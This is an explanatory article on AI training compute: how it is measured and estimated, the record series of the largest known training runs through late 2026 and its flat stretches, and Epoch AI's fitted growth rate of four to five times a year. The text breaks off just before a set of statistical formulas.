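# The largest AI training run and the compute trend line: why one rises in steps and the other smoothly

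## Training compute and the two ways of charting it

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers carry out while a developer trains an AI model. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT require an enormous amount. In 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimated that this amount was growing by a factor of four to five each year. Its *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026, gives a factor of five each year since 2020 for the leading language models.

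For part of that period, though, the largest known training run grew much more slowly. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), and the run took about 2×10^25 arithmetic operations (a 2 followed by 25 zeros). The largest model that any company had released by the end of 2024 took at most 5×10^25, an increase of at most two and a half times in 28 months. If the largest run had grown four times a year, it would have increased 25 times, to about 5×10^26. At five times a year, it would have increased more than 40 times, to about 9×10^26.

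People in the industry noticed the flat stretch while it lasted. Patel and Nishball wrote in *100,000 H100 Clusters* (June 2024) that every model released since GPT-4 had used roughly as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI supplies both the growth rate and the standard estimates of the individual runs, so conflicting datasets can't explain the gap.

### What the unit counts

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second. Writers shorten both to "FLOPS", so the two are easily confused. Patel and Nishball calculate that 100,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip one generation newer than those OpenAI used) could repeat GPT-4's training in four days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training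 runs*, calculates that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs a month, each using the same amount of compute as the original but finishing sooner.

Figures for the same run can differ because of counting conventions. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of its database documentation on unreported figures, counts that instruction as two FLOP, so an author who counts it as one will get half the total. Epoch AI also doesn't adjust for precision. It counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, even though chips typically process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. Some papers use the petaflop-day, which is a little under 10^20 FLOP. GPT-4's training comes to about 250,000 petaflop-days.

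A model is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During a training run, the computer feeds batches of examples through the model and changes the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the model's errors. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training is everything done afterwards to make the model better at tasks. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure grades the model's answers and the training favours those that score well.

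"Training compute" normally means the compute of the final run alone, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses the phrase this way. It excludes experiments, failed attempts, smaller trial models and the later work of answering users. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2.

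There is less agreement about whether to count post-training. Epoch AI's database counts pretraining compute in its main column, including that of any pretrained model the developer built on, and records fine-tuning compute separately. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act (2025) include fine-tuning in the total for the largest models, along with the compute used to generate any private synthetic training data. The choice probably matters little for a model of GPT-4's generation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) still described pretraining as the dominant part of training compute. The choice matters more as developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

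### Estimating a run from its size or its hardware

Developers of the largest models seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. If they know the model's size and the quantity of its training data, they can count the operations:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or word fragments into which developers split text. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. The computer first runs the token forward through the model to get a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. It then works backward to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass requires two calculations at every layer, one for the layer's parameters and one for its inputs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute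 of deep learning models* explains that each takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP. In an example from the European Commission's guidelines, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12, or about 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

The formula counts active parameters because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters. For a model that uses an eighth of its parameters per token, the full count would overstate the compute eightfold. The formula also leaves out some operations that take more compute as the text gets longer, but for most models this omission is minor. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8×10^25 with the simple formula and 4.06×10^25 with a detailed count, a gap of about 6%.

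The alternative is to work from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for one chip, in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and some calculations can't start until others finish. Epoch AI's documentation gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, while Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60%. Because utilisation is often a guess, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

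For GPT-4 it doesn't. OpenAI's technical report withheld the model's size, its hardware and its training compute, in a passage that the LifeArchitect page *GPT-4* quotes. What outsiders have is secondhand reporting, chiefly Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an annotated web copy of part of that article, has the inputs: about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, running for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation. The A100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers is 3.12×10^14 FLOP per second. Taking the middle of each range:

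- 25,000 chips × 3.12×10^14 = 7.8×10^18 FLOP per second at peak
- 7.8×10^18 × 0.34 = 2.65×10^18 FLOP per second achieved
- 95 days = 8.2 million seconds
- 2.65×10^18 × 8.2 million = 2.2×10^25 FLOP

SemiAnalysis gives 2.15×10^25 and Epoch AI lists 2.1×10^25, so the differences are only rounding and the exact choice of inputs.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so an error in any one of them puts the compute estimate off by the same proportion. If the true number of chips was 20% lower than assumed, the true compute was also 20% lower. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at the values above.

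| Changed input | Estimate for GPT-4 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 20,000 chips | 1.7×10^25 |
| 30% utilisation | 1.9×10^25 |
| 50% utilisation | 3.2×10^25 |
| 90 days | 2.1×10^25 |
| 100 days | 2.3×10^25 |
| Peak speed from the wrong line of the datasheet | 4.4×10^25 |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. Nvidia's datasheet also lists a doubled peak speed for the A100, which applies only when half of the model's parameters are zero, so it isn't relevant to ordinary training. Errors can also combine. Using the low ends of the reported ranges for both utilisation and time gives 1.9×10^25, and using the high ends gives 2.4×10^25.

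Patel and Nishball reported the 20,000 chips in the first row in a SemiAnalysis article published a year after the original. They gave the same 90 to 100 days and the same total of 2.15×10^25. These three figures are consistent only if utilisation was about 42%, well above the 32–36% in the earlier account, so at least one of the reported inputs must be wrong. The matching totals don't independently confirm each other, because SemiAnalysis published both.

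Epoch AI lists GPT-4 in its documentation as an example of its "speculative" category, for which the 90% confidence range runs from 31 times below the estimate to 31 times above it. That range looks too wide for GPT-4. Even at perfect utilisation, 25,000 A100s running for 95 days would yield only 6.4×10^25 FLOP, three times the estimate, and a total 31 times below the estimate would mean that the chips were almost idle. If the reporting on the cluster is anywhere near right, the realistic uncertainty is a factor of about two. Developers have the full logs and can make more accurate estimates, though the European Commission allows even them a 30% margin of error.

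### Logarithmic charts and growth rates

Training GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took roughly a seventieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. On a linear chart tall enough to show GPT-4, GPT-3 would sit almost on the bottom line, and earlier models would be too close to zero to see. Charts of training compute therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies compute by the same number, usually ten. The distance from 10^23 to 10^24 is the same as the distance from 10^24 to 10^25. Each tenfold step is called an order of magnitude.

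On this scale steady multiplication looks like a straight line. If compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it is C₀ × g^t, and its logarithm is log C₀ + t × log g. The slope of the line is log g. With logarithms to base ten, the slope is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, and the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log g. Different sources quote different versions of the same rate:

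| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 | 4× |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 0.40 | 6.25× |
| 4× | 6 months | 0.60 | 16× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 25× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 100× |

Over five years, compute that grows five times a year increases about three times as much as compute that grows four times a year (3,125-fold against 1,024-fold), even though the doubling times are less than a month apart. The conversions also help to check one claim against another. *Trends in AI* says that compute among the five largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. That is four orders of magnitude, which should take 5.7 years at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so the total and the annual rate agree.

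Large differences look modest on a logarithmic chart, including the growth during the flat stretch. In the 28 months from the end of GPT-4's training to the end of 2024, the largest run grew only from 2×10^25 to 5×10^25, or 0.4 of an order of magnitude. Compute would grow that much in about seven months at five times a year, and in about eight at four times a year. A twofold error in estimating a model's compute shifts its point by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, equal to five to six months of growth at these rates.

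### The record series and the fitted trend

Estimates of models' training compute, plotted on a logarithmic scale against date, are scattered but trend upward. There are two common ways to summarize them with a line.

The record series keeps only the largest run known at each date. It jumps when a new model uses more compute than the current record and otherwise stays flat, so it looks like a staircase on a chart. The height of each step depends on the compute estimate for a single model.

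The staircase also depends on whether models are dated by training or by release. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, but OpenAI released it only in March 2023. GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model released in 2025, probably trained from May to September 2024, judging by Epoch AI's reconstruction of OpenAI's spending. The flat stretch therefore lasts through the end of 2024 on a chart that uses release dates, but would end some months sooner on one that uses training dates. The series also includes only known runs, so it omits any that a company keeps secret.

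The fitted trend uses many models at once. An analyst first decides which ones to include. A common choice is the frontier models, meaning those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The analyst then looks for the straight line

log C = a + b × t

that lies closest to their points, where t is the date in years. "Closest" normally means that the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to the smallest possible total. The slope b gives the growth factor, 10^b per year, so a slope of 0.65 is a rate of about 4.5 times a year. The other number, a, sets how high the line sits on the chart. Headlines about compute growth quote the slope and almost never mention the height.

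## Listing the largest runs from GPT-3 to late 2026

According to the figures below, eight language models have held the record for largest training run since 2020. The last column shows whether each figure is a disclosure or an estimate. In a disclosure, the developer publishes the total training compute or the inputs for calculating it. In an estimate, outsiders derive the total from indirect evidence, such as reported hardware or test scores. The table leaves out guesswork about what seems plausible, which makes up much of what people write about the models of 2026.

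| Model (developer) | End of training | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Step over last record | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Unknown | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | – | Disclosure |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | Unknown | October 2021 | 8.6×10^23 | 2.7× | Disclosure of size and data |
| PaLM (Google) | Unknown | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 2.9× | Disclosure |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 8× | Estimate from reported hardware, low precision |
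| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | Unknown | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | 2.4× | Estimate from test scores and hardware, low precision |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | January 2025 (pretraining) | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 9× | Early estimate from hardware and company statements, high precision |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Unknown | July 2025 | About 5×10^26 | 1.1× | Estimate, precision not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Unknown | September 2026 | Nearly 10^27 | About 2× | Estimate relayed by the press |

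"Release" here means the first public announcement, which can come before public access. For example, Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 but didn't open it to the public until February 2024.

The first three totals follow from the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, because the developers published both the parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D). OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, on 270 billion tokens, and Google trained PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. PaLM was barely larger than Megatron-Turing NLG, so nearly all of the increase in compute between them came from the extra text.

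A chart of the record for the largest training run across all of AI would show an earlier flat stretch, just before GPT-3. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, report that two Go-playing systems from DeepMind, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017. Each took more than ten times as much compute as any model before them. The next model of a similar scale, Google's chatbot Meena, appeared only in 2020.

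### How good the estimates are

From GPT-4 onward, every total in the table is an estimate. Epoch AI keeps a list of models above 10^25 FLOP and rates each estimate as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. The labels are only a rough guide, because GPT-4 is rated low-precision in the mid-2025 version of the list but speculative in the database documentation.

Gemini 1.0 Ultra has the least certain compute estimate of the record-setting runs before 2025. Epoch AI combined what it knew about Google's hardware with imputation, which infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so Epoch AI takes a set of models with known compute and fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute for each benchmark. It then finds the compute that matches the other model's score on each curve and takes the median.

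Epoch AI tested imputation by holding back models with known compute, one at a time, and estimating their totals. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For the largest Llama 3 model, the method gave 2.6×10^25, while the true figure was 3.8×10^25. For DeepSeek-V2, a much smaller Chinese model, it gave 4.6 times the true figure. If the Gemini estimate is off by the average factor, the true total could be as low as 2.3×10^25, about level with GPT-4, or as high as 1.1×10^26. The hardware evidence should narrow that range somewhat.

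Imputation also tends to overstate the compute of newer models, because better training methods produce higher scores from the same compute. Epoch AI gave this as its reason for not imputing a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also doesn't use imputation for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, since these do extra computation while answering and their scores may relate differently to training compute.

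Grok 3's place on the list is more certain. In the first half of 2025, Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, using the training time, the available hardware and statements from xAI and its founder, Elon Musk. The figure is best read as an early estimate, but even if it were twice the true value, Grok 3 would still be well above every earlier model on the list.

Grok 4 is effectively tied with Grok 3, so the case for counting it as a separate record is weak. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at about 5×10^26 FLOP, in a summary of its findings that doesn't include the derivation. That is 9% more than the figure for Grok 3, a difference much smaller than the likely error in either number.

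### How the rules change the flat stretch

The length and height of the flat stretch between GPT-4 and Grok 3 depend on the rules used to build the series, and one rule that sounds defensible removes it entirely.

| Rule | Flat stretch | Record at the start | Record just before Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates, Gemini Ultra included | March 2023 to February 2025 (23 months) | 2.1×10^25 | 5.0×10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
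| Release dates, Gemini Ultra left out | March 2023 to February 2025 (23 months) | 2.1×10^25 | 3.8×10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Training dates, Gemini Ultra included | August 2022 to January 2025 (29 months) | 2.1×10^25 | 6.4×10^25 (GPT-4.5) |
| Release dates, only disclosures and high-precision estimates | None | – | 3.8×10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) |

Using training dates instead of release dates moves the start of the flat stretch back by seven months, but the end by much less. Musk announced at the start of January 2025 that Grok 3's pretraining was complete, and xAI released the model about six weeks later. The 28 months from August 2022 to the end of 2024 mix the two rules, since they start when OpenAI finished training a model and end with a count of released models. By release dates alone, the period is a little over 21 months.

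The choice of date also affects growth rates. Compute rose about 22-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 3, which means it grew about 5x a year measured by release dates, or about 3.6x a year measured by training dates. The first rate matches Epoch AI's headline rate, and the second is well below it.

GPT-4.5's place in the list depends more than any other model's on whether runs are dated by training or release. Epoch AI estimates its compute at 6.4×10^25, with low precision. OpenAI released it ten days after Grok 3, so it never held the record by release date. If OpenAI finished training it around September 2024, as the spending data suggest, it held the record by training date for about four months. Even so, it would hardly have ended the flat stretch, because the estimate is only 28% above the one for Gemini Ultra and about three times the one for GPT-4.

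Gemini Ultra's compute estimate is low-precision, but leaving it out makes less difference than one might expect. Without it, GPT-4 keeps the record until July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI rates its estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8×10^25 FLOP, as high-precision because Meta published the model's size and the amount of training data. (OpenAI's GPT-4o, released two months earlier, has the same estimated total, but with low precision.) Leaving out Gemini Ultra lowers the record just before Grok 3 from 2.4 to 1.8 times GPT-4's compute. With Gemini Ultra included, Llama 3.1 405B never holds the record.

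A strict rule against low-precision estimates has a much larger effect, because it excludes GPT-4 too. The record would then rise from PaLM's 2.5×10^24 in April 2022 to 1.0×10^25 with Inflection-2, whose developer announced its compute in November 2023. GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, would raise it to 1.2×10^25 in January 2024, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B to 1.8×10^25 that June. Llama 3.1 405B would follow a month later. Over those 27 months, the record would increase 15-fold, or about 3.3 times a year.

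This version of the series is wrong, because GPT-4 clearly set a record even though nobody outside OpenAI knows the exact figure. Its estimated compute is eight times PaLM's total, and the uncertainty in that estimate is about a factor of two. A better rule is to compare the likely error with the size of the step. GPT-4 and Grok 3 pass easily. Gemini Ultra is borderline, since its step of 2.4 times is about as large as the average imputation error.

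GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, fails the test. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate of its training compute is 2.2×10^25 FLOP, 5% above the estimate for GPT-4. A program that picks the largest number in the database would report a new record that month, but the evidence doesn't support one.

Adding an undisclosed model to the list can raise the record at a given date but can't lower it. GPT-4 was undisclosed from August 2022 until March 2023. During those months, anyone listing the largest runs would have put PaLM first, though it used an eighth of GPT-4's compute.

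Rahman and colleagues acknowledged in April 2024 that labs may keep large models secret and that nobody knows how many have gone unnoticed. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were then the largest models in their dataset. The team calculated that fourfold annual growth would carry the top models past 10^26 FLOP during 2024. No model with a known compute estimate reached that level by the end of the year. If a developer secretly trained one that did, the flat stretch was shorter than any version in the table.

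Epoch AI looks for large models by reviewing releases from developers with enough hardware for very large runs. It also checks leaderboards for models that score at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. It would therefore probably miss a model that a lab trained with a lot of compute and then shelved because the results were disappointing. Some announced models also have no compute estimate. Epoch AI believes that training o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, took more than 10^25 FLOP, but doesn't estimate how much more.

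### The record since Grok 3

For more than a year after Grok 3, no known model clearly surpassed its training compute. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, at 1.5×10^26, about a third of Grok 3's total. This estimate is speculative. Epoch AI reasoned that the model was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably took between 1×10^25 and 4×10^25, and arrived at a likely range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26. Even the top of that range is less than half of Grok 3's compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it was also far below Grok 3.

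In September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In October, Aatish Bhatia estimated the new model's training compute in graphics for The New York Times' *What are data centers doing?* (2026). Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) reports that Bhatia relied on Epoch AI's estimates and put GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations, more than 50 million times the compute of GPT-1 in 2018.

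The comparison with GPT-1 makes "nearly" more precise. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats the newspaper's count of 18 quintillion operations (1.8×10^19) for GPT-1. Fifty million times that is 9×10^26, so the estimate for GPT-6 Astra lies between about 9×10^26 and 10^27, roughly twice Grok 4's total.

Info Data doesn't specify whether this figure includes post-training. It defines the figure as the number of additions and multiplications in training, describes pretraining, and then mentions that later stages follow. If Bhatia took the number from the main column of Epoch AI's database, which excludes post-training, the full total for GPT-6 Astra is higher, possibly much higher if OpenAI used heavy reinforcement learning.

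GPT-6 Astra's design also makes its training compute harder to estimate. Latent.Space calls the model "lightly looped". A looped model sends each token through some of its layers more than once, so training takes more than the usual 6 FLOP per token for each parameter in those layers. Putting the plain parameter count into C ≈ 6 × N × D would therefore underestimate the total.

#### What Anthropic disclosed

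On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that most of "the Claude models we released this year", including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some used far less. The disclosure gives an upper limit for an unnamed group of models but no total for any single one.

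The limit appears to include post-training. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish later confirmed this on X. If so, the pretraining compute of these models was lower still.

"Most" allows for exceptions, which McCandlish doesn't identify. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, which share an underlying model, took more than 10^26, and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov's figure for the original version of Fable, 3×10^26, is also a guess, and would mean that the model used less compute than Grok 3.

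Nesov's earlier guesses show how far off such reasoning can be. Nesov had supposed from chip counts and Anthropic's prices that the company initially trained its Opus 4 series with about 3×10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov concluded that several of those models probably used fewer than 10^26 operations. For the new guess, Nesov assumed that Anthropic used the equivalent of 25,000 H100 chips instead of 50,000, and 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones.

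McCandlish's statement is little evidence of how much compute other companies use. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has no access to its competitors' training figures and believes it trains more efficiently than they do. OpenAI, Google or xAI could therefore have done a much larger run even if a Claude model used less than 10^26 FLOP.

#### A second flat stretch

The known figures show a second flat stretch after Grok 3. In the more than 18 months between Grok 3's release in February 2025 and GPT-6 Astra's in September 2026, the record rose by only about 9%, from Grok 3 to Grok 4, and that increase is within the margin of error. If the record had grown by a factor of four to five each year from Grok 3's level, it would have been between 4×10^27 and 5.5×10^27 when GPT-6 Astra came out, four to six times the estimate for that model.

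It isn't clear that GPT-6 Astra ended the second flat stretch. It about doubled the record, a smaller advance than Gemini Ultra made over GPT-4, and most analysts count Gemini Ultra as part of the first flat stretch. Over equal lengths of time, the record grew by similar amounts in the two stretches. It grew at most 2.4-fold in the 21 and a half months from GPT-4's release to the end of 2024, and about twofold in the 21 and a half months from Grok 3's release to early December 2026.

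Any of four unreleased models might belong at the top of the record series. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out. OpenAI's chart of the same kind includes an unreleased model from November. None of the four can be added to the series yet, because loss alone doesn't reveal how much compute a developer used.

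Guesses about the next step have also come down. Nesov previously guessed that a leading 2027 model would take 6×10^27 operations on 8-bit numbers. Nesov now writes that Anthropic has delayed a large pretraining run until January 2027. Nesov expects that run to take about 1.5×10^27 operations on 16-bit numbers, about 50% more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

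## Fitting the growth rate of four to five times a year

The figure of four to five times a year comes from an analysis that Epoch AI published in May 2024. It updated *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which found that training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every six months after that. For the update, Epoch AI fitted growth rates to several overlapping groups of models. The main results ran from 4.1 to 9.5 times a year, and Epoch AI recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary. That range reflects a judgement about which fits matter most. It isn't a confidence interval or the result of any single fit.

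### Which models count

Epoch AI started with 333 compute estimates for "notable" models released between 2010 and May 2024, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. A model was notable if its paper had more than 1,000 citations, it achieved a state-of-the-art result on a well-known benchmark, it was historically important, or it was used in a product with many users.

A model can meet any of these conditions without being large. Epoch AI's later table of notable models includes both GPT-4 and Swift, a robotics model from the same year that took about 400 million times less compute. Most points in this group lie far below the largest run.

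For the frontier fits, Epoch AI kept only models that were in the top ten by training compute when they were released. The compute needed to enter the top ten can only rise, so if a developer switches to smaller models, those models are left out of the sample and don't lower the trend line.

Sevilla and colleagues had instead picked out the unusually large models by eye, then set a cut-off of 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of models from about the same date, which reproduced their choice. Compute for that group grew only 2.3 times a year from 2016 to 2022. Epoch AI replaced this rule because it was sensitive to outliers and to the number of small models in the database. On the 2024 data, the old rule gives growth of 3.7 times a year since 2010, while the top-ten rule gives 5.3, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap.

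The exact number of models in the top group matters much less. Epoch AI repeated the frontier fit for every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, and the rate stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. This offers only limited reassurance, because the groups share many of the same models and the test used a single straight line from 2010 onwards, which is the wrong shape for frontier models.

### The fits and their intervals

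For each group, Epoch AI fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale and used a method called the bootstrap to calculate an interval for the growth rate. It drew a new sample from its list at random, with replacement, so some models appeared more than once and others not at all. It then refitted the line, repeated the process 1,000 times and reported the range that contained most of the slopes. The interval shows how much the growth rate depends on which models were on the list, but it doesn't allow for an error that many of the compute estimates share.

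| Group | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | From 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Notable models | From February 2022 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |
| Frontier models | From 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo systems | From about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | From mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
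| OpenAI's top models | From August 2017 | 5.3× | 2.5–10.2× |
| Google DeepMind's top models | From July 2012 | 4.9× | 3.8–6.1× |
| Meta's top models | From July 2015 | 7.1× | 4.8–10.1× |

Epoch AI labels its range for the ten largest language models a 90% interval in the text but an 80% interval in the summary table. If 80% is right, a 90% interval would be more than a quarter wider.

The summary omits the highest rate in the table, 9.5 times a year. Epoch AI's explanation is that language models started small and were catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds until around the release of GPT-3 in 2020. After that, compute for the ten largest language models grew about five times a year. This is a sensible reason to set the higher figure aside, but the later rate is less certain than it looks, because it rises to 6.7 times a year if the fitted line is allowed to jump as well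 as change slope in 2020.

The fit for notable models since February 2022 covers only 27 months, and its interval implies total growth of between 2.5-fold and about 260-fold over that time. Epoch AI took the central estimate of 4.4 times a year as a sign that the trend had held, but the data are also compatible with a drop to 1.5 times a year, so they are weak evidence either way.

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone is even noisier: 10.9 times a year, with an interval from 4.0 to 62.6, from only five models. Growth also slowed over time, so the average of 10.9 is too low for the early years and too high for the later ones. By the estimates in Epoch AI's later table, compute rose about 100-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-2 in eight months, 160-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in 15 months, and 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in 34 months.

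In a separate analysis of frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI split the growth in training compute into three factors. Each year, chip speed grew 1.4 times, the number of chips in a run 1.7 times, and the length of the run 1.5 times. For models with all three figures, the product of the three grew 4.3 times a year, close to the 4.2 that Epoch AI got by fitting training compute directly. The agreement is a useful check on the arithmetic, but not a fully independent one, because many of the compute estimates come from the same hardware figures.

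### The bend around 2018

Before Epoch AI's update, Lohn (2023) argued in *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that growth at the frontier was slowing. Lohn used Epoch AI's data but kept only models with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute. (Epoch AI's summary describes them as "within 10%" of the record, which sounds much stricter.) A line with a bend fitted these models far better than a straight one.

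A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more numbers to adjust. Lohn therefore compared the two with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a score that penalises each extra number and is lower for the better model. The bent line scored 32 points lower than the straight one. On the scale Lohn cites, a difference between 5 and 10 is strong evidence.

Epoch AI tested a bent line too, along with a line that both jumps and bends and a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. For notable models, none of the three was reliably better than a straight line. Some results were absurd, such as an interval of 3.9 to 107,494 times a year for recent growth on the bent line, presumably because some of the random samples left only a short stretch after the bend.

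For frontier models, a line with a bend fit better than a straight line in every random sample, and the best-fitting date for the bend was January 2018. The growth rate after the bend depends on whether the line may also jump and whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the two DeepMind systems from 2017.

| | Bend only | Bend and jump |
|---|---|---|
| With the AlphaGo systems | 3.3× (2.8–4.1×) | 4.4× (3.7–5.3×) |
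| Without them | 4.2× (3.6–4.9×) | 4.8× (3.8–6.0×) |

Over two years, the lowest of these rates gives 11-fold growth and the highest gives 23-fold.

Epoch AI preferred to leave the AlphaGo systems out of the fit. These systems used most of their training compute to generate data from simulated games, which makes them poor examples of how developers train other models. They also affect the fit strongly, because two very high points in 2017 make growth look faster before that date and slower afterwards.

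Epoch AI writes that with the AlphaGo systems included, the best fit has a recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year. But the line with a jump has a better BIC score in Epoch AI's own results (195 against 201), and it gives 4.4. Without the AlphaGo systems, the line with only a bend scores slightly better and gives 4.2. The better-scoring line therefore gives almost the same rate with or without these systems, so excluding them matters less than Epoch AI suggests.

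Epoch AI's later table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5×10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4×10^20, both less than a hundredth of the earlier estimates. At these values, neither system was ever the largest run. The revised table still shows a flat stretch before GPT-3, but at a different time. Google's translation system GNMT sets a record of 6.6×10^21 FLOP in September 2016, and the record rises only to 8.7×10^21 over the next three years, until Nvidia's Megatron-BERT reaches 2.2×10^22 in September 2019.

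The AlphaGo systems had already distorted one well-known forecast. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) found a 300,000-fold increase in compute between the two systems in its title. Its fit to 15 models gave a doubling time of 3.4 months, or growth of about 11.5 times a year. By 2021, a model would have needed roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3 to stay on that line (Lyzhov, 2021, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*).

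Sevilla and colleagues warned for this reason against fitting a line to record-setting models, since a few outliers are likely to dominate it. For example, their own list had seven record holders from 2016 to 2022, including the two AlphaGo systems. When they removed those two, the list grew to nine, because four models that had used less compute than AlphaGo became record holders.

Lohn and Epoch AI agree that compute at the frontier grew faster before about 2018 than after it, but they explain the slowdown differently. Lohn thought that rising costs and diminishing returns were discouraging companies from building larger models, and doubted that anyone could return to the pace of the 2010s. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly until runs of about 10^22 FLOP began to require large dedicated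 clusters. If so, the slowdown was a one-time drop to a rate that developers could sustain. Both explanations imply a bend at about the same time, so the fits can't show which is right.

### Why the interval doesn't predict the next record

In the estimate "4.2 times a year, with an interval from 3.6 to 4.9", the interval shows how precisely the data determine the slope of the line. It is not a forecast that next year's largest run will be 3.6 to 4.9 times this year's, because individual models can be a long way from the line even when the slope is known almost exactly.

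The textbook formulas make the difference clear. Let s be the typical vertical distance between the models and the line, n the number of models, and S the sum of the squared distances of their dates from the average date t̄. Then:

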